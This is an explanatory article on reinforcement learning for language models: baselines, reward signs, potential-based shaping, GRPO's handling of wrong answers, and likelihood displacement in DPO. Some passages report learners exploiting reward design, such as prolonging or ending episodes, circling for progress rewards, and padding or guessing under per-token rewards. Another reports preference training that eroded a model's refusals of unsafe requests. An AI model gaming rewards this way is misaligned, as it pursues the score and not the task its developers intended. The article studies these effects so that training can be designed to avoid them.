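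If the baseline exceeds the best available reward, every action has a negative advantage and is punished. Mei and colleagues showed that the natural policy gradient then lowers the probability of whichever action it has just sampled and never settles, even on the best action. Its committal rate is 0, which shows that a low rate, though necessary for success, does not guarantee it.

*Small steps no more* (2025) later gave a more favourable result for the plain policy gradient, proving that without a baseline it converges to the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate. The proof assumes that no two actions have the same average reward, whereas a language model may have many equally correct responses to one prompt. It also covers only bandits in which each action has its own logit.

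Convergence can also take a very long time. In the same work's simulations of a four-armed bandit, all ten runs quickly found the best arm at learning rates of 1 and 10. At a learning rate of 100, one run in ten was still far from the optimum after a million steps, and at 1,000, three in ten were. A low committal rate does not prevent long delays. In a 20-armed test with very noisy rewards, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* started a learner with an 88% preference for an arm worth 0.95. The learner took about eight million steps to move to the best arm, worth 0.97.

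### Rewards at every step

In all these examples, adding a constant to the rewards leaves the best action unchanged. It can change the best action when a task has many steps and the learner's behaviour determines how many. An episode is one run through such a task, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Adding a constant c to the reward at each step adds c times the number of steps to the return, so longer episodes gain or lose more.

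Take a robot that earns 10 points for reaching a goal. It can drive there in 20 steps, wait for the time limit at 100 steps, or end the episode after two steps by driving off a ledge. The table gives the return for each choice.

| Behaviour | Steps | No step reward | +1 per step | −1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal | 20 | 10 | 30 | −10 |
| Wait for the time limit | 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
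| Drive off the ledge | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

A large enough bonus for every step makes waiting the best choice, and a large enough penalty makes driving off the ledge the best choice. The goal remains the best choice here for bonuses below 0.125 and penalties below about 0.56. A baseline can't correct for a constant that is too large, because it changes how an algorithm estimates the update, whereas a reward at each step changes which behaviour has the highest return.

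Both problems occur in imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert. In one common approach, a second network, the discriminator, scores how closely each step resembles the expert's behaviour, and a formula converts that score into a reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes how formulas that produce only positive rewards encourage the learner to prolong the episode, while those that produce only negative rewards encourage it to end the episode early.

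*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that positive rewards at each step suit tasks where the aim is to survive, while penalties at each step suit tasks where the aim is to reach a goal quickly. But if an episode can end in several ways, a large penalty can lead the learner to take the shortest way out without finishing the task. One remedy is a formula that can give either sign, such as log D − log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that a step came from the expert. This removes the built-in preference for longer or shorter episodes, although a learner still gains by stopping if most of its steps earn negative rewards.

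The sign matters in these tasks because an agent normally receives zero reward after an episode ends. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) replaces that implicit zero with a learned reward for the state after the episode ends. In the robot example, one could similarly subtract 1 point for every unused step up to the limit of 100. Each behaviour would then lose 100 points in total, and reaching the goal would again be best.

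### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add rewards for partial progress, a practice called reward shaping, because a learner rewarded only at the goal may take a very long time to find it. The added rewards can create loops in which the learner keeps collecting them. Brown University (2024) lecture slides describe a soccer robot that gets a reward for scoring and a smaller one for reaching the ball. The rewards for reaching the ball can add up to more than the reward for a goal.

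In their first experiments for *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

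Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the additions that avoid this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a move from s to s′, the learner receives the extra reward

F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 1, the extra reward F is the rise or fall in potential. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F never changes which policy is best. They also proved that any other added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some task, unless the designer knows more about how the task works.

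The extra rewards cancel along the way. With γ = 1, an episode through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to the end receives

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(end) − Φ(s_last)] = Φ(end) − Φ(s₀)

If every final state has a potential of zero, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the learner did in between. This also holds with discounting, and a University of Queensland textbook describes the shaped return as the original return minus the potential of the starting state. Every policy's return from a given start changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

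Klassen illustrates the theorem with a small version of the bicycle task. The bicycle loses 1 point for each step along a row of positions, and the final move to the goal earns 100. Suppose there are four positions and the bicycle starts at the first. A fixed bonus of 3 for each step forward would reward riding back and forth. Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions, and 0 for the goal, remove that incentive.

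| Route | Original return | With +3 for each step forward | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 97 |
| One step back on the way | 95 | 107 | 95 |
| Ten steps back on the way | 77 | 116 | 77 |

With potentials, each step back loses the agent the 3 points it earned by stepping forward. The agent loses the remaining 9 on the final move, so the last column equals the first.

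The theorem therefore allows a penalty of any size for moving to a worse state, as long as the learner recovers the same amount by returning to the better one. It does not allow a fixed penalty for every step. With a discount factor below 1, a constant reward would count as potential-based if it continued forever after the episode ended, but it normally stops when the episode does.

The theorem also rules out a lasting penalty that depends on the final outcome. If an overdose and a near miss both end the episode, they must have the same potential, so shaping cannot make one worse than the other overall. A graded penalty on final answers therefore changes the objective itself. This is appropriate if the designer considers an overdose worse than a near miss, but the theorem then no longer guarantees that the best policy will stay the same.

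### One reward per response

A language model's response usually receives a single reward, so adding a constant to that reward adds the same amount whether the response is five tokens long or 5,000. Using rewards of 0 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 therefore does not encourage longer or shorter responses.

The sign of a reward can matter when some responses don't receive a grade. Suppose a wrong answer earns −1, while a response that reaches the length limit without an answer is left ungraded and earns 0. The model then does better by writing until the limit than by giving a wrong answer. Grading the unfinished response −1 as well removes that incentive.

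A penalty for each token brings back the problem of episode length. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and each token subtracts 0.001. On a hard problem, a model that writes 800 tokens of working might be right 60% of the time, for an average return of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. If it guesses in ten tokens and is right 10% of the time, it averages 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09. The penalty makes guessing the better policy. A bonus of 0.001 per token would instead encourage padding, since a wrong answer of 5,000 tokens would earn 5.

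Potential-based shaping can penalise steps within a response without this side effect. Let the potential of an unfinished solution be its estimated chance of ending in a right answer. If an arithmetic slip reduces that chance from 0.7 to 0.2, the model receives −0.5 at the slip, and correcting the error restores the lost points. The shaping rewards sum to the same amount over the whole response whatever the model writes, so even a poor estimate would not change which policy is best. It could still slow learning by penalising correct steps.

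## How reinforcement learning for language models discards wrong answers

The simplest reinforcement learning recipes delete responses that a verifier marks wrong. GRPO penalises them, but only if the model also gave a correct response to the same prompt.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a model writes responses, a verifier checks them, and the model then trains on the right ones as if a person had written them. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied an early version to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-J wrote a line of reasoning and an answer for each problem. The researchers kept the reasoning that led to right answers, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the fine-tuned model to write the next round.

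If the model in the dose example writes ten responses, about four will be "50 mg", and only those become the training set. The near misses, overdoses and abstention are discarded, though they still lose probability as "50 mg" gains it. Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that training only on correct responses approximates REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, where a wrong response has zero weight. The main difference is that fine-tuning takes many steps on the same responses before the model writes new ones.

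Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, made the zero weight explicit. Their method, ReST-EM, maximises the average of

r(x, y) · log π(y | x)

over sampled responses, with r equal to 1 or 0. They used it to train Google's PaLM 2 models on 7,500 mathematics problems and 2,342 programming problems. The models improved considerably, but the gains shrank after a couple of rounds.

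A finer grading scale would not by itself introduce penalties here. The earlier ReST method accepted graded rewards but trained only on responses above a threshold, so every response below it had zero weight, however bad it was. *RAFT* (2023) trains on the best of K responses to each prompt, so even when all K are poor, it makes the least poor one more likely.

Deleting failures also means that a problem the model never solves adds nothing to the training set. Zelikman and colleagues found that progress stopped once the model solved no new problems. To address this, they gave the model the right answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training. The hint supplies information that the failed attempts lacked. However, in preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that such hints produced many more solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning.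 A verifier that checks only the answer will accept these solutions.

### How GRPO sets the penalty

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a cheaper alternative to methods that train a second network to predict rewards. The model writes a group of G responses to each prompt, and the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose two responses in a group of eight are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right response gets 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The same calculation for other groups of eight gives:

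| Right responses out of 8 | Advantage of a right response | Advantage of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in general, with n⁺ right and n⁻ wrong responses, each right response gets an advantage of √(n⁻/n⁺) and each wrong one gets −√(n⁺/n⁻). These values are the same whether the verifier gives 1 and 0 or +1 and −1, because subtracting the mean removes any added constant and dividing by the standard deviation removes any change of scale.

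The penalty therefore depends on how rare errors are in the group, not on how bad they are. If a group contains seven responses of 50 mg and one of 55 mg, the near miss gets −2.65. If another group contains two responses of 50 mg and six of 500 mg, each overdose gets −0.58, less than a quarter of the penalty for the near miss.

Training makes this pattern more extreme. In *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through GRPO training on competition mathematics. As its accuracy rose, the advantages of right answers shrank towards zero, while the remaining errors became rarer and received larger penalties. Clipping limits the effect of these penalties. Once a token's probability has fallen by a set fraction, often a fifth, since the model wrote the response, a negative advantage pushes it down no further until the next batch.

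Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, also penalises rare errors more. It gives each wrong response an advantage equal to minus the share of right responses, which is −0.25 when two of eight are right and −0.875 when seven are.

Rare correct answers get the largest positive advantages, even when they are lucky guesses. Sixteen random guesses at a multiple-choice question with four options would produce four right answers on average, so if only one of sixteen responses is right, it was quite possibly a guess. Wang and colleagues calculate that GRPO gives that response an advantage of +3.87.

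The update for the whole prompt follows a simple rule, which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive. If k of G responses are right, the update is

(√(k(G − k)) / G) · (s₊ − s₋)

where s₊ is the average gradient of the log-probability over the right responses and s₋ is the same average over the wrong ones. The first factor is the standard deviation of the rewards. In a group of eight, it is 0.5 when four responses are right, 0.33 when one or seven are, and zero when the responses are all right or all wrong.

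### All-wrong groups

If each response to a prompt is right with probability p (the prompt's solve rate), then all G responses in a group are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G.

| Solve rate | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

If a model solves each prompt 1% of the time, a developer who samples eight responses per prompt would have to try about 13 prompts to find one with a right response.

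All-wrong groups are common. Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics with 16 responses per prompt. Nearly 45% of groups were all wrong early in training, and about 35% at the end. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four responses while training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics. Of these groups, 55% were all wrong and another 14.5% were all right, so 69% produced no update.

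The average solve rate understates how many groups produce no update. With a solve rate of 0.25 on every prompt, only 32% of groups in that run would have produced no update. But solve rates vary widely between prompts, and many prompts are almost always or almost never solved.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, compared two versions of GRPO at a series of checkpoints, scoring each relative to the better of the two. The share of prompts with all-wrong groups had a correlation of −0.86 with this relative test score. This strong correlation does not show that the missing updates caused the lower scores. A weaker model solves fewer training problems, so it would have more all-wrong groups even if they did no harm.

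Discarding all-wrong groups should also do limited harm. Bay and Yearick show that subtracting the group's mean reward is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to subtracting the average reward of the other responses. That average doesn't depend on the response being scored, so Williams's proof applies. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average update therefore still points in the direction that raises the solve rate, even though all-wrong groups contribute nothing. But these groups waste computation. On a hard prompt, most attempts leave the model unchanged, and a rare success then changes it a lot.

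### How little a failure reveals

In information theory, an event of probability P carries −log₂ P bits of information, so likely events carry little. At a solve rate of 0.01, a success carries 6.6 bits and a failure about 0.015, so eight failures in a row carry about 0.12 bits. At a solve rate of 0.5, either outcome carries one bit. At a solve rate of 0.99, a failure carries 6.6 bits.

A failure also does not identify the right answer. Suppose the answer to a problem is a whole number from 0 to 999 and a model guesses at random. A success identifies the answer, but a failure rules out only the number guessed and leaves 999 candidates.

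The same imbalance appears in the logits. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 and one wrong answer a probability of 0.3. If it samples that wrong answer and gets an advantage of −1, a step of size 1 lowers the wrong answer's logit by 0.7. The right answer's logit rises by only 0.01, and the logits of the other wrong answers rise by 0.69 in total. If the model instead samples the right answer and gets an advantage of +1, the same step raises its logit by 0.99.

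However, failures are far more common. In 100 responses to this problem, the model succeeds once on average, which adds 0.99 to the right answer's logit. The 99 failures add 0.01 each, for the same total. The totals match for the same reason that rewards of 1 and 0 have the same average effect as rewards of 0 and −1. But the increase from failures is spread over many small updates, each of which changes the logits of wrong answers much more. In a real network those larger changes can do damage, because the answers share parameters.

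### Resampling

The simplest remedy for all-wrong groups is to replace them. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, does this with a filter called dynamic sampling. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the algorithm drops every group that is all right or all wrong. It continues with new prompts until mixed groups fill the batch.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. The model scored 30% when trained with plain GRPO. Four other changes to the algorithm raised the score to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50%. Dynamic sampling required more responses per step, but training reached a given score sooner because it needed fewer steps. The test is small, and because the researchers added dynamic sampling last, the eight-point gain may depend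 on the earlier changes.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports another experiment, in which dynamic sampling with eight responses per prompt increased the resources needed for training without improving accuracy. It attributes this to filtering, which can remove the right responses to a prompt and leave only worse ones to compare. The filter in *DAPO* drops whole groups, so it would not have this effect, and the two experiments may have tested different methods.

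Dynamic sampling fills the batch with useful groups, but it still discards the wrong answers to the hardest prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that using the same group size for every prompt biases training towards problems of medium difficulty, and proposes more attempts at hard ones. Bay and Yearick calculated that for a prompt with a solve rate of 0.5, a group of 11 attempts gives an average update within 5% of what a very large group would give. At a solve rate of 0.05, the group needs 69 attempts.

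AERO, a method from Zhang and colleagues, starts with eight responses per prompt. If all are wrong, the model writes two more at a time until one is right or it reaches its limit on attempts. For prompts that remain unsolved, AERO uses (c + 1)/(n + 2) as the baseline instead of the average reward, where c is the number of right responses out of n. After eight failures the baseline is 0.1 instead of 0, so wrong responses get a small negative advantage. AERO also trains on fewer responses per prompt. It used about 48% less computation than GRPO and matched or slightly exceeded its accuracy. Because AERO changes several things at once, this result does not show how much the new baseline contributed.

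It is hard to establish how companies treat all-wrong groups when training their leading models. Yu and colleagues complained in 2025 that the reports on OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 left out key details of training, and their own first attempt with GRPO scored 17 points below DeepSeek's result for the same base model. Published research has continued to use their filter, dynamic sampling. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) requires at least one right and one wrong response in every group. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) also starts with the filter, then gives extra weight to rare right answers on hard prompts.

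### Fixed penalties

Nie and colleagues kept the groups in which every response was wrong and changed the advantage to +1 for a right response and −1 for a wrong one, whatever the rest of the group contains. This is equivalent to REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline.

They proved that the penalties in all-wrong groups help on average. Let q = 1 − p be the chance that a response is wrong. The average of ∇ log π over wrong responses is ∇q/q. A group is all wrong with probability q^G, and each response in it has an advantage of −1, so these groups contribute

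−q^G · ∇q/q = q^(G−1) · ∇p

to the average update. This points in the direction that raises the solve rate. It is strongest relative to ∇p on hard prompts, where q is close to 1. If the model cannot produce a right answer at all, ∇p is zero and the penalties give no useful direction.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained the Qwen model for 200 steps with groups of four and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The model scored 25.5% before training. The usual GRPO advantage raised its score to 28.4% and the fixed one to 73.8%, averaged over seven runs. With groups of eight, the GRPO advantage reached 81.7% and the fixed one 85.8%, so doubling the group size removed most of the difference.

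The model probably learned less mathematics than the 45-point gap suggests. In a separate test on 200 of the questions, with different generation settings, the untrained model got 81.4% right on a single attempt, the model trained with the GRPO advantage got 85.3%, and the one trained with fixed advantages got 93.2%. The untrained model may therefore have done badly on the main test largely because of the format or length of its answers.

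An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) also used rewards of +1 and −1 without a baseline and four responses per prompt. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on problems that ranged from school exercises to olympiads. Dropping the groups in which all four responses were wrong gave the largest improvement of any change they tested, while dropping those in which all four were right helped little. The model averaged 28.5% on three mathematics benchmarks with both kinds of group removed, 24.2% when it trained on every group, and 28.4% with GRPO. Xiong and colleagues suggest that updates from all-wrong groups are noisy and misleading.

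The difference in difficulty may explain the conflict. If a model can solve 80% of its training problems, a failure carries 2.3 bits of information and the right answer is already likely, so a penalty moves a good deal of probability towards it. On problems that the model rarely solves, the same penalty mostly moves probability between wrong answers. Nie and colleagues' results on MATH-500, a harder benchmark, fit this account. Their models trained with groups of eight averaged 29.3% with fixed advantages and 32.3% with the GRPO advantage. However, each average comes from only three runs, and the fixed-advantage scores ranged from 21% to 43%. Nie and colleagues did not compare their method with dynamic sampling, so it is unclear which remedy works better.

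### Penalties weighted by confidence

Feng and colleagues use the model's confidence to tell wrong answers apart. Their method, LENS, starts from a loss of −log(1 − c/D) for a wrong answer, where c is the model's confidence in that answer and D is a scale that depends on the question. This loss penalises confident errors most, as does the unlikelihood term of Welleck and colleagues, which has the same form with D = 1.

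For long responses, LENS measures confidence by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, since the probability of the whole response would mostly reflect its length. A wrong response then receives the reward

r = −(1/G) · c / (D − c)

In an all-wrong group, D is twice the highest confidence in the group. LENS subtracts the group's average reward to get the advantages, and multiplies the contribution of all-wrong groups by 0.25.

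Suppose a model answers the dose question eight times without getting it right. Five responses are 500 mg, which the model gives a probability of 0.6, and three are 55 mg, with a probability of 0.3. D is then 1.2. Each overdose gets a reward of −0.125 and each near miss gets −0.042. The average is −0.094, which gives the following advantages before the final weighting:

| Response | Model's probability | Reward | Advantage |
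|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mg (five times) | 0.6 | −0.125 | −0.031 |
| 55 mg (three times) | 0.3 | −0.042 | +0.052 |

LENS makes the near miss more likely, even though it is wrong. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so LENS moves probability from the wrong answers the model is more confident in to those it is less confident in. That is an improvement in this case, but if the model had been more confident in the near miss (55 mg) than in the overdose, LENS would have made the near miss less likely and the overdose more likely.

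Moving probability away from confident errors makes the model more likely to produce other answers, which can help it find the right one. Feng and colleagues trained two models with 16 responses per prompt and tested them on the MATH benchmark of competition problems. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k responses is right.

| Model | Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
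|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GRPO | 54.1% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LENS | 56.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | GRPO | 67.1% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | LENS | 68.6% | 84.4% |

These are averages of two runs. The gains were larger on the harder problems, where all-wrong groups are most common. LENS changes the penalties in mixed groups as well, but Feng and colleagues report that using it only in all-wrong groups also produced strong improvements.

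## Why pushing down wrong answers can damage a model

Developers often weaken or drop penalties even when they have plenty of wrong answers to learn from. Rewarding a response changes the model less and less as the response's probability approaches 1, but penalising a response has no natural end point. The probability removed from a wrong answer may also go to one that is no better, and penalising a failed solution makes its correct steps less likely along with the mistake.

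### A ceiling but no floor

The logarithm of a probability cannot exceed zero, but it has no lower limit. Cutting a response's probability from 0.2 to 0.02 lowers its natural log-probability by 2.3, and each further tenfold cut lowers it by the same amount. A training objective that improves as log-probabilities fall can therefore improve without limit.

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, studied what happens when the responses come from a fixed policy μ, such as an older version of the model. With rewards of +1 and −1, applying REINFORCE to these responses without any correction maximises

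Σ over right responses μ(y) · log π(y) − Σ over wrong responses μ(y) · log π(y)

The first sum is highest when the model matches μ as closely as possible on the right responses. The second sum grows without limit as the model's probability for any wrong response in the data approaches zero.

On-policy sampling limits the problem, because a model rarely samples a response once training has made it improbable. In the dose example, each sampled overdose with an advantage of −1 lowers that answer's logit by 1 − π, where π is its current probability. The table shows this reduction multiplied by how often the overdose appears in the data. Fresh responses come from the current model, while old ones were sampled when the model gave 500 mg a probability of 0.2.

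| Current probability of 500 mg | Average push from fresh responses | Average push from old responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.20 |
| 0.002 | −0.002 | −0.20 |

When training uses old responses, the push against the overdose answer grows slightly stronger as the model becomes less likely to give it. By then, the push hardly makes that answer any rarer, but it still changes parameters that are also used for other answers.

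Pushing down wrong answers can also promote text that is not in the data, because each penalty raises the other logits in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose 1% of the old model's responses are right and 99% are wrong, and the current model gives a probability of 0.01 to the right answer and 0.3 to some text that the old model never wrote. The average step raises the logit of the right answer by 0.02 and that of the unseen text by 0.29.

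Le Roux and colleagues split the loss into four parts, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. KL(p ‖ q) is the average of log(p/q) under p. It is zero when the two are identical, and infinite if q gives no probability to something that p can produce. With a baseline c, the loss is

C + R⁺ · KL(μ⁺ ‖ π) − R⁻ · KL(μ⁻ ‖ π) − c · KL(μ ‖ π)

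Here μ⁺ is the distribution of positively rewarded responses in the data, weighted by their rewards, and R⁺ is their average contribution to the reward. μ⁻ and R⁻ are defined the same way for negative rewards, with the minus signs removed, and C is a constant. Lowering the second part pulls the model towards the right responses, while lowering the third drives it away from the wrong ones without limit.

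On old data, the last part pulls the model back towards the policy that wrote the responses if the baseline is negative, and pushes it further away if the baseline is positive. With fresh responses, μ equals π and this part has no gradient, so the baseline does not change the average update. A negative baseline thus restrains the penalties, but it guarantees stability only if it is as low as the lowest reward. With rewards of +1 and −1, that baseline is −1, which makes the advantages 2 and 0, so the model learns nothing directly from its wrong answers.

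To test this, Le Roux and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write 16 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, then trained it on this fixed set. With uncorrected REINFORCE, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of the model's outputs no longer contained the phrase that introduces the final answer. Training on only the correct solutions was stable.

Developers rarely train a model only on fresh responses from its current version. They often generate responses on some machines while others continue training, or take several training steps on each batch. They may also pause a long response and let a later version of the model finish it. In *BAPO*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) varied the age of the responses used in GRPO training. Training was stable with fresh responses, but older ones made it unstable and sometimes caused a sudden collapse.

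### Where the removed probability goes

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three answers, A, B and C. The table shows the probabilities after one negative update with an advantage of −1 and a step size of 1.

| Penalised answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

Penalising the most likely answer flattens the distribution, but penalising the least likely answer, C, sharpens it. A gains all the probability that C loses and some of B's, even though B was not penalised.

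The most likely answer gains most because the update raises the logit of each unpenalised answer by that answer's own probability. For a small step, an unpenalised answer becomes more likely only if its probability plus that of the penalised answer exceeds the sum of the squares of all the probabilities, which is 0.46 here. When the update penalises C, B becomes less likely because the probabilities of B and C add up to only 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

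If B is the right answer, penalising the wrong answer C makes B less likely. With fresh samples, this does little harm on average, because the model produces A six times as often as C, and each penalty on A makes B more likely. This offsetting effect isn't guaranteed with old data, which may consist mainly of answers that the current model is unlikely to produce.

Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They used it to explain an earlier observation that training for too long on old pairs of preferred and rejected responses makes even the preferred ones less likely. Their remedy is to train on both the preferred and the rejected responses first, so that the rejected ones are less improbable when the penalties begin. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), attributes the effect to badly applied negative updates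 rather than to negative updates in general.

Xi and colleagues derived a similar rule for entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability. Penalising likely tokens raises entropy, while penalising unlikely tokens lowers it. Rewards have the opposite effect, so rewarding a likely token also lowers entropy.

This makes the squeezing effect hard to isolate in reinforcement learning. In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and tested it every 100 steps on the 2025 AIME problems. The model's pass@128 did not rise steadily. Huo and colleagues blame squeezing for this, but rewarding answers that were already likely could have had the same effect.

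Their remedy alternates GRPO with likelihood training on the model's own responses, favouring those to which it gave low probability. Some of these responses are wrong, so the method deliberately restores probability to failed attempts. On one mathematics contest, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a pass@128 of 63.3%, 10 percentage points higher than with GRPO alone.

### Likelihood displacement in preference training

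Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a widely used method for training on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It maximises

log σ( β · log[π(y_w)/μ(y_w)] − β · log[π(y_l)/μ(y_l)] )

where y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, μ is a fixed reference model, usually the starting model, and β sets the scale. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

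The loss falls whenever the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. Suppose the preferred answer is 50 mg and the rejected one is 500 mg. If training lowers the probability of 50 mg from 0.4 to 0.2 and that of 500 mg from 0.2 to 0.02, the ratio between them rises from 2 to 10, and with β = 1 the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.18. But the two answers' combined probability has fallen from 0.6 to 0.22, and the lost 0.38 has gone to responses outside the pair.

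Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and produced it in a very simple setting. They trained three models on one prompt per run, with one token as the preferred answer and another as the rejected one. For every model, the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training was at least 0.21, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

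| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Examples of tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |

The last case is harmless, since the model still agrees. In the other two cases, training a model to prefer one way of disagreeing over another made it more likely to agree.

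Softmax alone cannot cause this. If each token had its own independent logit, a DPO step would raise the preferred token's logit, lower the rejected token's by the same amount and leave the others unchanged, so the preferred token would always gain probability. In a real model, each logit is the dot product of a hidden vector representing the text so far and a vector for that token, so a step that changes the hidden vector changes all the logits at once.

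A toy version with one number in place of each vector shows how "Yes" can gain the most. Let the tokens' numbers be +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Each logit is the token's number times a hidden value h. To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training must raise h. If h rises by 1, the logit of "Never" falls by 2, that of "No" falls by 1 and that of "Yes" rises by 1. This widens the gap between "No" and "Never" as intended, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

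For longer responses, Razin and colleagues found that the danger is greater when the model's hidden vectors for the two responses are more similar. They then used DPO to train Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests. Many training pairs contained two similar refusals, and probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. The model's refusal rate on a benchmark of unsafe requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses prevented this drop and worked better than adding likelihood training on the preferred responses.

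DPO does limit its steps, multiplying each by a factor that shrinks as the gap widens, from 0.5 at the start to 0.17 by the end of the dose example. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports that in models that handle images and text, this factor often reduces the steps too little when the rejected response was already improbable.

### Penalties on correct steps

When a correct step is penalised because of a later mistake, the penalty can be offset if the step also appears in successful solutions. In a GRPO group with two right responses, at +1.73 each, and six wrong ones, at −0.58 each, the pushes on a correct first line cancel if all eight responses contain it. But if the line appears in all six wrong solutions and only one of the right ones, it receives 1.73 − 3.46 = −1.73 in total and becomes less likely, even though it is correct.

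Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how penalising wrong answers affects right ones. They sampled eight responses to each mathematics question and kept the questions with both right and wrong responses. For each question they reset the model, made a single GRPO update and checked how much the log-probability of the right responses had changed. For many questions it barely rose, and for some it fell. When they removed the negative advantages and repeated the update, the gains were much larger overall, and several times larger for many questions.

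The questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong responses that were nearly right, or that gave the right answer in the wrong format. One question asked how many primes below 30 are odd. The failed solution listed the primes correctly and set out the right method, but it left 29 out of the list of odd numbers and answered 8 instead of 9, so GRPO penalised the whole solution, including the correct steps.

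Deng and colleagues trace the damage to tokens in wrong responses whose hidden vectors resemble those in right ones. In the primes example, these tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", all parts of correct reasoning. Their method, NTHR, finds such tokens by comparing each wrong response with the right ones in its group, then reduces or removes the penalty on those tokens.

| Model and training data | GRPO | Positive advantages only | NTHR |
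|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, MATH | 41.1% | 39.8% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, DeepScaleR | 37.8% | not tested | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct, MATH | 11.7% | not tested | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, MATH | 27.0% | not tested | 28.5% |
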